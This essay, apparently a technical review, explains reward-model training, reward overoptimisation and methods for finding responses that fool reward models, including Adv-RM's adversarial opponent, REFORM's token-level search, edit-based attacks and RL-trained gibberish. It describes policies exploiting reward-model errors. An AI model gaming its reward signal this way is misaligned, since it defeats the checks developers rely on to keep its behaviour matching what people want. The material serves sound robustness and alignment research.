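# Whether adversarially trained reward models agree better with human preferences

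## What a reward model learns and what it means to agree with people

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how well people would like the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because training an assistant takes far more judgments than people can supply. They fit the reward model to a limited set of human comparisons, then train the policy, the language model that will answer users, to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

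Reward models give high scores to some responses that any person would reject, which are called adversarial responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Adversarial training means searching for such responses and training the reward model to score them lower. The resulting model may agree better with people, or it may only resist the particular kinds of responses that the search found. To tell which, one needs to know what a reward model learns and what "agreement" means.

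### From comparisons to scores

A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. This produces a preference pair, with a chosen and a rejected response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people instead picked the best of four responses, so they compared more options for each prompt they read. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

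The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. It sets the probability that a person picks response A over response B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the person had picked the other response, the gap would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The model therefore changes most on pairs it gets confidently wrong, and barely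 changes on a pair it already orders correctly with a gap of 4 (probability 0.98).

This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The loss constrains scores only for responses in the dataset and, ideally, for similar responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate for all others.

Human choices are also noisy, which limits how often any reward model can match them. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a large reward model label 300,000 pairs twice, once by always choosing the higher-scored response and once by choosing at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of the pairs. Even the model that produced the random labels would therefore match only about 66% of them by picking the higher-scored response, so a low agreement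 rate can be due to noise in the labels as much as to flaws in the model.

### Why training on the scores brings out their errors

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy produces, and π₀ the policy before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The weight β sets the price of moving.

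The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability exactly proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The exponential explains much of what goes wrong, because it amplifies the reward model's overrating. If the reward model overrates a response by 2 points and β = 1, the best policy gives that response about 7 times the weight, relative to other responses, that it would have with a correct score. With β = 0.5 the factor is 55, and with β = 0.2 it is about 22,000. Underrating does much less damage because it only makes a response rare. A test set counts both kinds of error equally, even though overrated responses become overrepresented in the trained policy's output.

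Using people to measure how bad this gets is hard because it takes a great many votes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

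The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell later. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on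 their training settings.

Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then true quality still rises when the score does, by half as much on average. Quality can fall only if its link to the score weakens as the responses change. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Longer answers may always be better among the training pairs, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

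Their appendix shows which answers a proxy of 12 million parameters picks for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picks "A sponge" from ten samples. It picks an answer about a tornado from a hundred, and the proxy score rises from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score falls from 0.48 to −0.34. It picks an answer about a pothole from 30,000, and the gold model scores that answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and results measured in gold reward show how well two reward models agree. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

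*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested this with human labellers, who compared reference summaries with summaries from policies optimised to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavy optimisation the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

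Collecting more comparisons is one remedy, but the returns are small. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in gold reward grows no faster than √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, however far the policy moves. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and M from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) fitted the peak gold reward closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy). Log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the exact shape is uncertain, but √M fitted far worse. Over that five-hundredfold increase in data, √(log M) rises by only about 40%. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about how good the responses are. Adversarial training drops this assumption, since it picks responses because the reward model seems to get them wrong. Aouad and colleagues leave open whether this allows gold reward to grow faster.

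No method will make an imperfect reward model entirely safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward function is constant. The realistic aim is a reward model that errs only on outputs the policy doesn't reach in training.

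### Four meanings of agreement

The usual measure is held-out agreement, which is the share of human-labelled preference pairs, unseen in training, that the reward model orders as people did. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution of response pairs, so the same reward model can have different accuracy on different sets of pairs. In RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy produces, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses may be misleading.

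Agreement on responses from unfamiliar models is therefore a separate question. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones. Random words are a crude substitute for a new model's writing, so the result shows that accuracy is sensitive to changes in the responses more than it estimates a realistic loss. The survey also cites accuracy drops of up to 7% when implicit reward models, which are derived from policies trained directly on preference pairs, judged another policy's responses. A reward model's confidence can become less reliable even when its ranking of responses does not, so *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tracks both accuracy and calibration (whether predicted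 probabilities match observed frequencies) under such shifts.

Agreement on adversarial responses is measured on texts chosen because the reward model fails on them. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reward model scores one response above another and a trusted judge ranks them in the opposite order. Their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against reward models near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs, so high agreement on held-out pairs evidently did not protect these models.

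Gains on difficult inputs can also come with losses on ordinary pairs. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in ways that should not change which response is better, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typing errors. They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On the benchmark's Chat Hard subset, this model was more accurate than a conventionally trained one on altered pairs (57.7% against 54.1%) but less accurate on the original pairs (66.4% against 70.6%). Whether it agrees better with people depends on which pairs one cares about. The alterations are also milder than true adversarial responses, because Wu and colleagues designed them by hand and did not target any particular reward model.

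Finally, a reward model can agree with people about which of two language models is better overall. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using 16,038 human comparisons of responses from 20 language models, collected on the public voting site Chatbot Arena. The reward model Athene-RM-70B matched the human vote on only 66.56% of pairs where the voter had a preference, but its ranking of the 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Mistakes on single pairs largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons if they do not favour particular models.

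The errors stop cancelling once a policy trains on the scores, because training favours whatever the reward model overrates. The falling half of the overoptimisation curve is a ranking failure of this sort, since the proxy scores the later policy above the earlier one when the gold model scores it below. Frick and colleagues then trained nine policies from the same starting model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on single pairs was the best predictor of how people ranked the trained policies. Rank correlation on the 20 existing models predicted almost nothing. Nine reward models and one training method are thin evidence, but the result suggests that a reward model can rank finished models well without being good for training a new one.

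Pair accuracy is a loose guide to the quality of the policy a reward model produces. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy and policy quality had a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could yield quite different policies.

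### The 2016 proposal and the comparison with images

The idea of attacking a reward function to improve it predates RLHF for chat assistants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a learning system as adversarial to its reward function, with an advantage because the system explores while the reward function stays fixed. Under the heading "Adversarial Reward Functions", the paper proposes making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations that the learning system rates highly but a human labels as poor. This agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the system it checks. The same list also includes ordinary adversarial training as a defence for learned rewards, but cautions that it covers only some forms of reward hacking.

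Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) named adversarial inputs as one possible source of undeserved reward. It argued that a better reward model would solve the problem in principle, but that whether this works in practice was "one of the biggest open questions" for the approach. It also noted that an agent has limited control over the reward model's input, because it has to bring about the corresponding situation in its environment. This protection mostly disappears for a language model, because its response is the reward model's input and it can produce nearly any text.

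Bukharin and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not implement its proposal and that relying on human annotators as it suggested would be expensive and difficult. Their method replaces the human with a second reward model. This makes the search affordable, but the method has to treat disagreement between the two models as a sign of disagreement with people.

Part of the hope for adversarial training comes from image classification. There, the method makes the small pixel change to each training picture that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered picture with its original label. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported that these classifiers rely on features closer to human perception. A map of the pixels to which they are most sensitive traces the edges and outlines of the object, while the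 same map for an ordinary classifier looks like noise. They were also less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unaltered pictures. By analogy, a reward model that no longer responds to odd surface patterns might have to respond to what people value in an answer.

The analogy with images is weakest when it comes to labels. A picture of a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a dog, so its correct label is already known. An adversarial response is a new text, often very different from the response it is compared with, so a judge has to establish that it is worse. The alterations in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are closer to the image case because they should preserve the original ranking of the two responses. But even adding quotation marks around a response might justify a lower score, so the benchmark tests the ranking rather than the scores. A freely written response has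 no original ranking to preserve. If the judge wrongly calls a good but unusual response bad, training lowers the score of a response people would have liked. The reward model then agrees less with people, even though it looks more robust when measured by that judge's labels.

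## How responses that fool the reward model are found

To retrain a reward model on its mistakes, developers first need adversarial responses, which are bad responses that the model scores highly. Running the reward model once shows whether a response scores highly, but a person has to judge whether it is bad, and people can't judge every response when a search tries a hundred thousand variants of one. Practical searches therefore use a faster substitute for human judgment. Some use a second reward model. Others generate text with a language model trained to write bad answers, or start from a response already labeled "rejected". The choice of substitute largely determines which mistakes a search can find.

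### Training an opponent

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write adversarial responses. It requires a set of prompts, the target reward model R₁, a second reward model R₂ and a starting policy. In their experiments, the starting policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They rescale both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because raw scores from two reward models have no common scale.

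The simplest objective would be the gap between the two scores. But a wide gap also appears when both models score a response highly and R₁ scores it higher still, and such a response may well be good. Adv-RM therefore gives R₂ more weight and sets a minimum for R₁. The opponent's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

- R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)
- R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average R₁ score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12 and used a penalty C of 25 points, so every response below the threshold should rank under every response above it. With λ = 10, this ranking can fail only if R₂ exceeds about 2.5, which is rare for a score with a standard deviation of 1.

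Take a prompt with T(x) = 0.2, λ = 10 and four responses with invented scores:

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10·R₂ | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Excellent answer | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Answer with gibberish in the middle | 0.6 | −1.7 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Pure nonsense | −1.4 | −2.6 | 1.2 | 24.6 | −26.4 |

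The answer with gibberish in the middle ranks first only when the weight and the threshold are used together. The plain difference R₁ − R₂ is largest for the excellent answer, which nobody should train against. The weighted difference alone is largest for pure nonsense, but R₁ already scores that low, so there is no mistake to correct.

The opponent writes four responses per prompt, and the training algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. In the example, the answer with gibberish gets a reward of 17.6 while the other three average −11.6, so the update makes responses like it much more likely.

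Adv-RM collects the responses that the opponent writes throughout training and keeps those that meet two conditions. R₁ must score the response above T(x), and its value of R₁ − λ·R₂ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the starting policy's own responses (a z-score above 1.96). If that mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 8, Adv-RM keeps the answer with gibberish, which has a z-score of 2.45, and discards the ordinary answer, which has a z-score of −0.19.

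The filter has to be this strict because moderate disagreement is a very weak indicator of a response's quality. In a simulation with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and gold reward among the starting policy's ordinary responses (−0.05). Among the opponent's responses, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. The term "disagreement" is also slightly misleading, because with λ = 10, a change of 0.1 in R₂ counts as much as a change of 1 in R₁. In practice, the search looks for responses that R₁ scores above average and R₂ scores extremely low.

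### How well the opponent does in simulation

The simulation follows the design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model, NVIDIA's reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, relabelled the preference pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. Bukharin and colleagues then trained R₁ and R₂ on these labels, starting both from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

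R₁ and the gold model can order two similar responses in opposite ways by chance, so to this ordinary criterion of success they added a strict one. R₁ must score the adversarial response above the starting policy's average, and the gold model must score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average. (They describe this as the bottom 5% of scores, but for normally distributed scores it is the bottom 2.5%.)

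Adv-RM met the strict criterion on all 128 test prompts. It made four attempts per prompt and submitted the one with the most disagreement. The main comparison was plain overoptimisation, in which a policy was trained on R₁ alone for 150 steps, three times as long as it took to reach the best policy. Its responses met the strict criterion 1.34% of the time. Many of them were good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting.

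This contrast suggests that Adv-RM is far better at exposing errors. But ordinary policy training seldom reached errors this severe, even when it ran for much too long, so Adv-RM may not find the errors a policy would exploit first.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured the success rate with parts of the method removed. The full method succeeded in 92.9% of cases, which matches its strict success rate on training prompts, so these figures probably come from the training prompts and not the test prompts. The rate was 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% without the unequal weights, and zero without the threshold. The invented example would suggest that last result, since an opponent with no threshold can collect its reward from text that both models score low. Bukharin and colleagues do not specify whether they removed the parts one at a time or cumulatively. If the removals were cumulative, the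 zero would come from removing all three parts.

Outside the simulation, they attacked three public reward models. They used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as R₂ against two of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. To attack the 70-billion-parameter model itself, they used an in-house reward model. Human annotators confirmed most of the resulting pairs. The opponent found a different weakness in each target. Missing punctuation fooled the 340-billion-parameter model, gibberish in the middle of long answers fooled the 70-billion-parameter one, and the Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt.

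Training the opponent against an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 12 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, the same as an ordinary policy training run.

### What two reward models get wrong together

Adv-RM can't find an error that R₁ and R₂ share, which Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation. Its training objective steers the opponent away from such errors. Suppose both models overrate padded answers, and one such answer scores 2.0 on R₁ and 1.9 on R₂. The opponent's reward is 2.0 − 19 = −17, lower than for either good answer in the table.

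The errors that both reward models share probably come from the data. In the simulation, both learned from the same labels, so if longer answers usually won, both learned to reward length. The seed mostly affects how the models score text unlike anything in the training pairs. The search will therefore probably find strange text but miss most common biases, and the three weaknesses it exposed in public reward models are consistent with this.

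A second reward model, R₂, trained on different data would share fewer errors with the target but would also make its own. If R₂ scores a good but unusual answer far too low, the answer looks like a successful attack, and only an outside judge can tell that it isn't one.

### Steering the text one token at a time

REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, does not use a second reward model. It looks for both false positives, which are bad responses that score above the chosen response to the same prompt, and false negatives, which are good responses that score below the rejected one. Adv-RM looks only for false positives.

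Pathmanathan and Huang use the language model that writes a response, in place of human judgment, to determine whether the response is good. They generate good responses with a language model they aligned with the preference data, and bad responses with one trained on the same data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. They assume that a response is good if the first gives it a high probability and bad if the second does.

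The search for a false negative then builds a response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word):

1. Take the prompt and the text so far, and list the five most probable next tokens under the aligned policy π.
2. Add each candidate to the text and score the unfinished response with the reward model r.
3. Keep the candidate t with the lowest value of r − α·log π(t), and repeat until the response ends.

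Suppose one candidate token has a probability of 0.6 and brings the score to 1.0, while another has a probability of 0.1 and brings it to 0.2. With α = 0.2 the values are 1.10 and 0.66, so the search picks the less likely token. With α = 1 they are 1.51 and 2.50, so the search picks the likelier one. The weight α sets how much fluency the search will give up for a lower score. The first version of the paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, which would favour unlikely tokens. For false positives, the search uses the policy with swapped labels and maximises r + α·log π(t).

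Scoring unfinished text is a shortcut, because the reward model was trained on complete responses. The proper score would be the average over every possible ending, which would take far too much computation. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on earlier work that found the score of the unfinished text good enough in practice. Even with this shortcut, a 200-token response takes 1,000 runs of the reward model.

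The search uses the 5% of training pairs that the reward model orders most confidently, and keeps a new response only if it reverses the order. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses is wide in these pairs, so each reversal is a large error.

The experiments used two safety-focused preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (42,537 training pairs) and Peking University's BeaverTails (75,077), so the 5% comes to about 2,100 and 3,750 pairs. The reward models started from two open language models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For comparison, Pathmanathan and Huang tried random changes to the text and an attribute-based method in which a large language model rewrites a response along named attributes. Both methods found false positives but no false negatives. REFORM found both, and against the Qwen model it also found failures that exploited language mixing, an attribute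 nobody had listed to try.

The advantage is thus clearest for false negatives, which matter less for policy training than for held-out agreement. REFORM missed some false positives. In the first version of the paper, *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) explain that REFORM found more of them when it chose from ten or more tokens instead of five, but the text became less readable. They kept five to avoid training on meaningless responses.

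The examples in that version also show that the assumption about good and bad responses can be doubtful. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter or confetti and scores 3.23, and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.73. The search produced a refusal that scores −3.56, which Pathmanathan and Huang present as a good response that the reward model wrongly rejects. But the refusal is full of garbled words, and many people would find it less useful than the chosen response. It may deserve a higher score than the rejected response, but that isn't obvious.

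Another prompt asks how to obtain personal data illegally. A misspelt answer listing methods scores 6.03, far above the chosen response at 3.38. The misspellings surely don't justify the higher score, so the reward model has made some error, but the chosen response also lists methods. There is no guarantee that a policy trained on such data will produce responses that are clearly good or clearly bad, and Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the responses to improve their quality.

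### Editing a response that is already bad

A search that starts from a labelled pair of responses can work without a second reward model or a trained policy. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edit the rejected response until it scores above the chosen one. They group reward models with other models that score text, such as those that rank passages in a search engine.

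They use three kinds of edit:

- **Character and word edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words, without regard to meaning.
- **Gradient-guided token swaps**, a technique called HotFlip, use the reward model's own parameters. Each token enters the model as a vector e. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to that vector, replacing the token changes the score by roughly (e_new − e_old)·g. One backward pass through the model therefore gives an estimate for every possible replacement, and the search runs the full model only on the most promising ones.
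- **Masked-language-model swaps** hide a word and let another model, here ModernBERT-large, propose words that fit the context.

A single edit is rarely enough, so the search applies edits one after another. It holds 16 versions of the response at a time, makes 16 variants of each and scores all 256. It then keeps the best 16, up to 8 of which can be carried over from the previous step. The search runs for up to 512 steps, so it can score about 131,000 variants of a single response.

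Tamber and colleagues trained their reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two public preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and the Skywork collection. For the attacks they drew 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses. They first removed every prompt on which any of the models under test already made a mistake, so the attacks began from pairs that all the models ordered correctly. Against the reward model without adversarial training, the results were as follows, with failed attempts counted as 512 steps:

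| Edit | Successful attacks | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 93.3% | 98 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% | 94 |
| Masked-language-model swaps | 99.3% | 49 |

Swaps chosen only to fit the context fooled the reward model more often than edits that used the model's parameters, and in about half as many steps, so access to the parameters was no great advantage. The swaps also left the text much more readable, while the other edits tend to turn it into nonsense.

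Differences in testing may explain why these rates seem to conflict with the results of Bukharin and colleagues, who tried an older word-substitution method called TextFooler in their simulation. It succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts by the ordinary criterion and on none by the strict one. Their version tried at most 100 variants of each response, and Tamber and colleagues show, for a search-engine model, that a small attack budget makes an adversarially trained model look much more robust than it is. TextFooler also started from an ordinary response, and its edits had to make the response worse according to the gold model. Tamber and colleagues start from a response that is already bad and never have anyone judge the edited version.

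This omission is safe for scrambled characters but less safe for plausible word swaps. If a response was rejected for giving the wrong year, a swap could put in the right one, and the higher score would then be correct. Nobody knows how many of the 99.3% are like this, though dozens of unplanned swaps will more often damage an answer than correct it.

In a fourth attack, Tamber and colleagues insert an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages into the chosen response without changing the rest. They put some sentences at the start, middle or end, and have a language model work others into the text. The attack succeeds if the score rises at all, since irrelevant text should never improve an answer. It succeeded in 2.3% of cases against the reward model and 31.2% against one of the search-engine models. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because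 this search makes one random change and doesn't build on changes that worked.

Larger reward models are not reliably harder to fool. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series trained on 26 million preference pairs. Sentence insertion succeeded more often as model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

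### Gibberish with high scores

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write meaningless text, with the target reward model's score as the only feedback. Meaningless text is a bad answer, so no second model is needed to judge it. Zhang, Huo and colleagues contrast their method with Adv-RM, whose adversarial model writes text that people can still read.

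The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Gibberish responses from two versions of the attack averaged scores of 33.6 and 43.8, while answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5. On 100 prompts with eight responses each, 97.6% and 100% of the gibberish responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B was nearly as vulnerable, with corresponding rates of 97.9% and 92.9%.

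Strange text does not automatically score highly. Random sequences of tokens averaged −3.4 on the main target, and none outscored GPT-5. The successful responses contain particular patterns that only optimisation found, and in one version of the attack the score also depended on length. When Zhang and colleagues cut those responses from 2,048 to 1,792 tokens, the average fell from above 30 to about 7. A developer who tested a reward model only on random tokens would therefore wrongly conclude that it handles nonsense well.

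A policy might never produce this text in ordinary training, which includes the KL penalty that Zhang and colleagues switched off. With the penalty, a lead of r points multiplies a text's original probability, relative to other responses, by exp(r/β). Suppose the original policy π₀ gives each of 1,000 gibberish tokens a probability of one in a thousand, so the whole text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. With β = 0.02, a lead of 26 points multiplies this by about 10⁵⁶⁵, which still leaves the text far too unlikely to appear. The real text's starting probability could be much higher, because the text is repetitive and repetition is easier to predict. Even so, the penalty makes gibberish a smaller danger than its score suggests.

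### Broken text, additions and fluent bad answers

Existing methods cover broken text better than any other kind of response that fools the reward model. Character edits, gradient-guided swaps and the gibberish attack produce almost nothing else, and Adv-RM often produces it too. These errors are easy to verify because any reader can see that the response is bad.

Good text with something added is harder to judge, since an answer with one stray sentence may still be useful. Tamber and colleagues avoid this problem when they insert sentences by requiring only that the addition not raise the score. Adv-RM found a related failure in long answers with gibberish in the middle, but only because one target reward model happened to have that weakness. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat whatever works, and Bukharin and colleagues describe the responses from theirs as not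 very diverse.

The searches find only some fluent but bad answers, such as REFORM's false positives, the more readable word swaps, and responses that repeat the prompt. None of the methods deliberately looks for well-written answers that contain a false claim or flatter the user. Adv-RM would find such an answer only if R₂ detected the problem. REFORM's policy for bad responses was trained mainly on safety data, so it would be more likely to write something harmful than something confidently wrong. Edits can start from a wrong answer, but they raise its score by exploiting the reward model's reaction to odd wording and do not make the answer more persuasive.

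This gap matters because policies start out fluent. The policy that Bukharin and colleagues deliberately overoptimised mostly wrote good answers with excessive formatting, and Gao and colleagues give the example of excessive length. Developers who rely on these searches will therefore train their reward models mostly on text that an ordinary policy is unlikely to write.

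## How the responses are labelled and used in training

The Bradley–Terry loss is computed on preference pairs, so each response the searches produce must be paired with another and labelled as better or worse. Instead of asking people for the label, most adversarial training methods assume the new response is worse, because the search was designed to find bad responses. The retrained reward model can then agree better with people only if people would have given mostly the same labels.

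### Where the labels come from

Adv-RM builds each new pair from two responses to the same prompt. The rejected response is one the opponent wrote and the filter kept. The chosen response is an ordinary one from the starting policy whose R₁ score is above the policy's average for that prompt. This threshold is meant to exclude poor answers. R₁, the model under attack, scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, so every added pair reverses its ranking. Bukharin and colleagues argue that they don't need annotators because their attacks succeed so often.

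Pathmanathan and Huang take a pair of responses that people have labelled and replace either the rejected response with a false positive or the chosen response with a false negative. The original annotators never saw the replacement, and its label depends only on which policy wrote it. Pathmanathan and Huang had Google's Gemini model check whether the responses belonged to their assumed class, but they used this check to evaluate the search. They trained on the responses directly, citing the cost of labelling.

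Tamber and colleagues require only that an edited response score no higher than its original, so they don't have to assume that the edited response is worse than some other response.

Adv-RM makes the strongest assumption, since it treats strong disagreement between R₁ and R₂ as proof that a response is bad. In the simulation, disagreement accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in gold reward among ordinary responses and 49% among the opponent's (the squares of the correlations, −0.05 and −0.70). R₁ gave similar scores to both sets, so differences in R₁ don't explain the contrast. Disagreement is therefore a fairly informative label for the opponent's responses but useless for ordinary ones.

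Half of the variation is unexplained even there, but the label only has to put two responses in the right order. In the simulation, the assumed order matched the gold model's ranking for 99.3% of attacks on training prompts. This figure is probably too optimistic, because it covers only the most extreme of four attempts per prompt and because R₂ was trained on the gold model's labels. A second reward model is unlikely to match people's preferences as closely as R₂ matched the gold model's.

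### What human annotators made of the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues also had four people judge the attacks on the three public reward models. The annotators saw 50 samples per attack method, did not know which method had produced which response, and could mark two responses as similar in quality. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 405B, compared responses to 128 prompts. The table gives the share of Adv-RM's attacks that each confirmed, meaning they preferred the response the reward model had scored lower.

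| Reward model under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The annotators confirmed only 13% to 24% of the attacks from TextFooler or an overoptimised policy, so they were not simply rejecting anything odd. For Adv-RM, the assumed label was usually right, but for two of the three models it was wrong or unsupported in about a fifth of cases (standard error 5 to 6 percentage points).

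The 24% is harder to interpret because each LLM judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. In many of the other 76% of cases, Llama 405B may have changed its verdict with the order rather than preferred the bad response. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool LLM judges too. That is plausible here, because the attacks on this model hid gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the judge and the target both come from the Llama 3 family. LLM judges also err by confirming too many attacks. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model, while people confirmed 20%. Replacing the assumed labels with an LLM judge's verdicts would therefore not reliably improve them.

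The annotators judged attacks on large public models, whereas Bukharin and colleagues retrained reward models with 8 billion parameters, so the share of wrong labels in their training pairs could be higher or lower than a fifth.

### How one adversarial pair changes a reward model

Once a pair has a label, Adv-RM and REFORM treat it like any other. For a chosen response c and a rejected response a, one step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the model's parameters by

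η · (1 − p) · (∇r_c − ∇r_a).

Here η is the learning rate, p = σ(r_c − r_a) is the predicted probability of the label, and ∇r is the direction in parameter space that raises a response's score fastest.

A toy reward model might score responses as r = 0.5·g + 1.0·ℓ, where g is 1 if the response contains gibberish and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is its length in hundreds of words. The chosen response has 100 words and no gibberish, so it scores 1.0. The adversarial response has 200 words, some of them gibberish, and scores 2.5. The gap is −1.5, so the model's probability p that the chosen response is preferred is 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. The factor 1 − p, which scales the gradient, is 0.82. That is about seven times the 0.12 for an ordinary pair that the model orders correctly with a gap of 2.

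With η = 0.1, the weight on gibberish falls from 0.5 to 0.42 and the weight on length falls from 1.0 to 0.92. Both fall by the same amount because the label does not show why the response is worse. Only other pairs can separate the two features. Adversarial pairs of equal length would lower only the weight on gibberish, and ordinary pairs in which people chose the longer answer would restore the weight on length. If the adversarial responses all share some harmless property, the reward model will learn to penalise that property too, unless the ordinary data counteract it.

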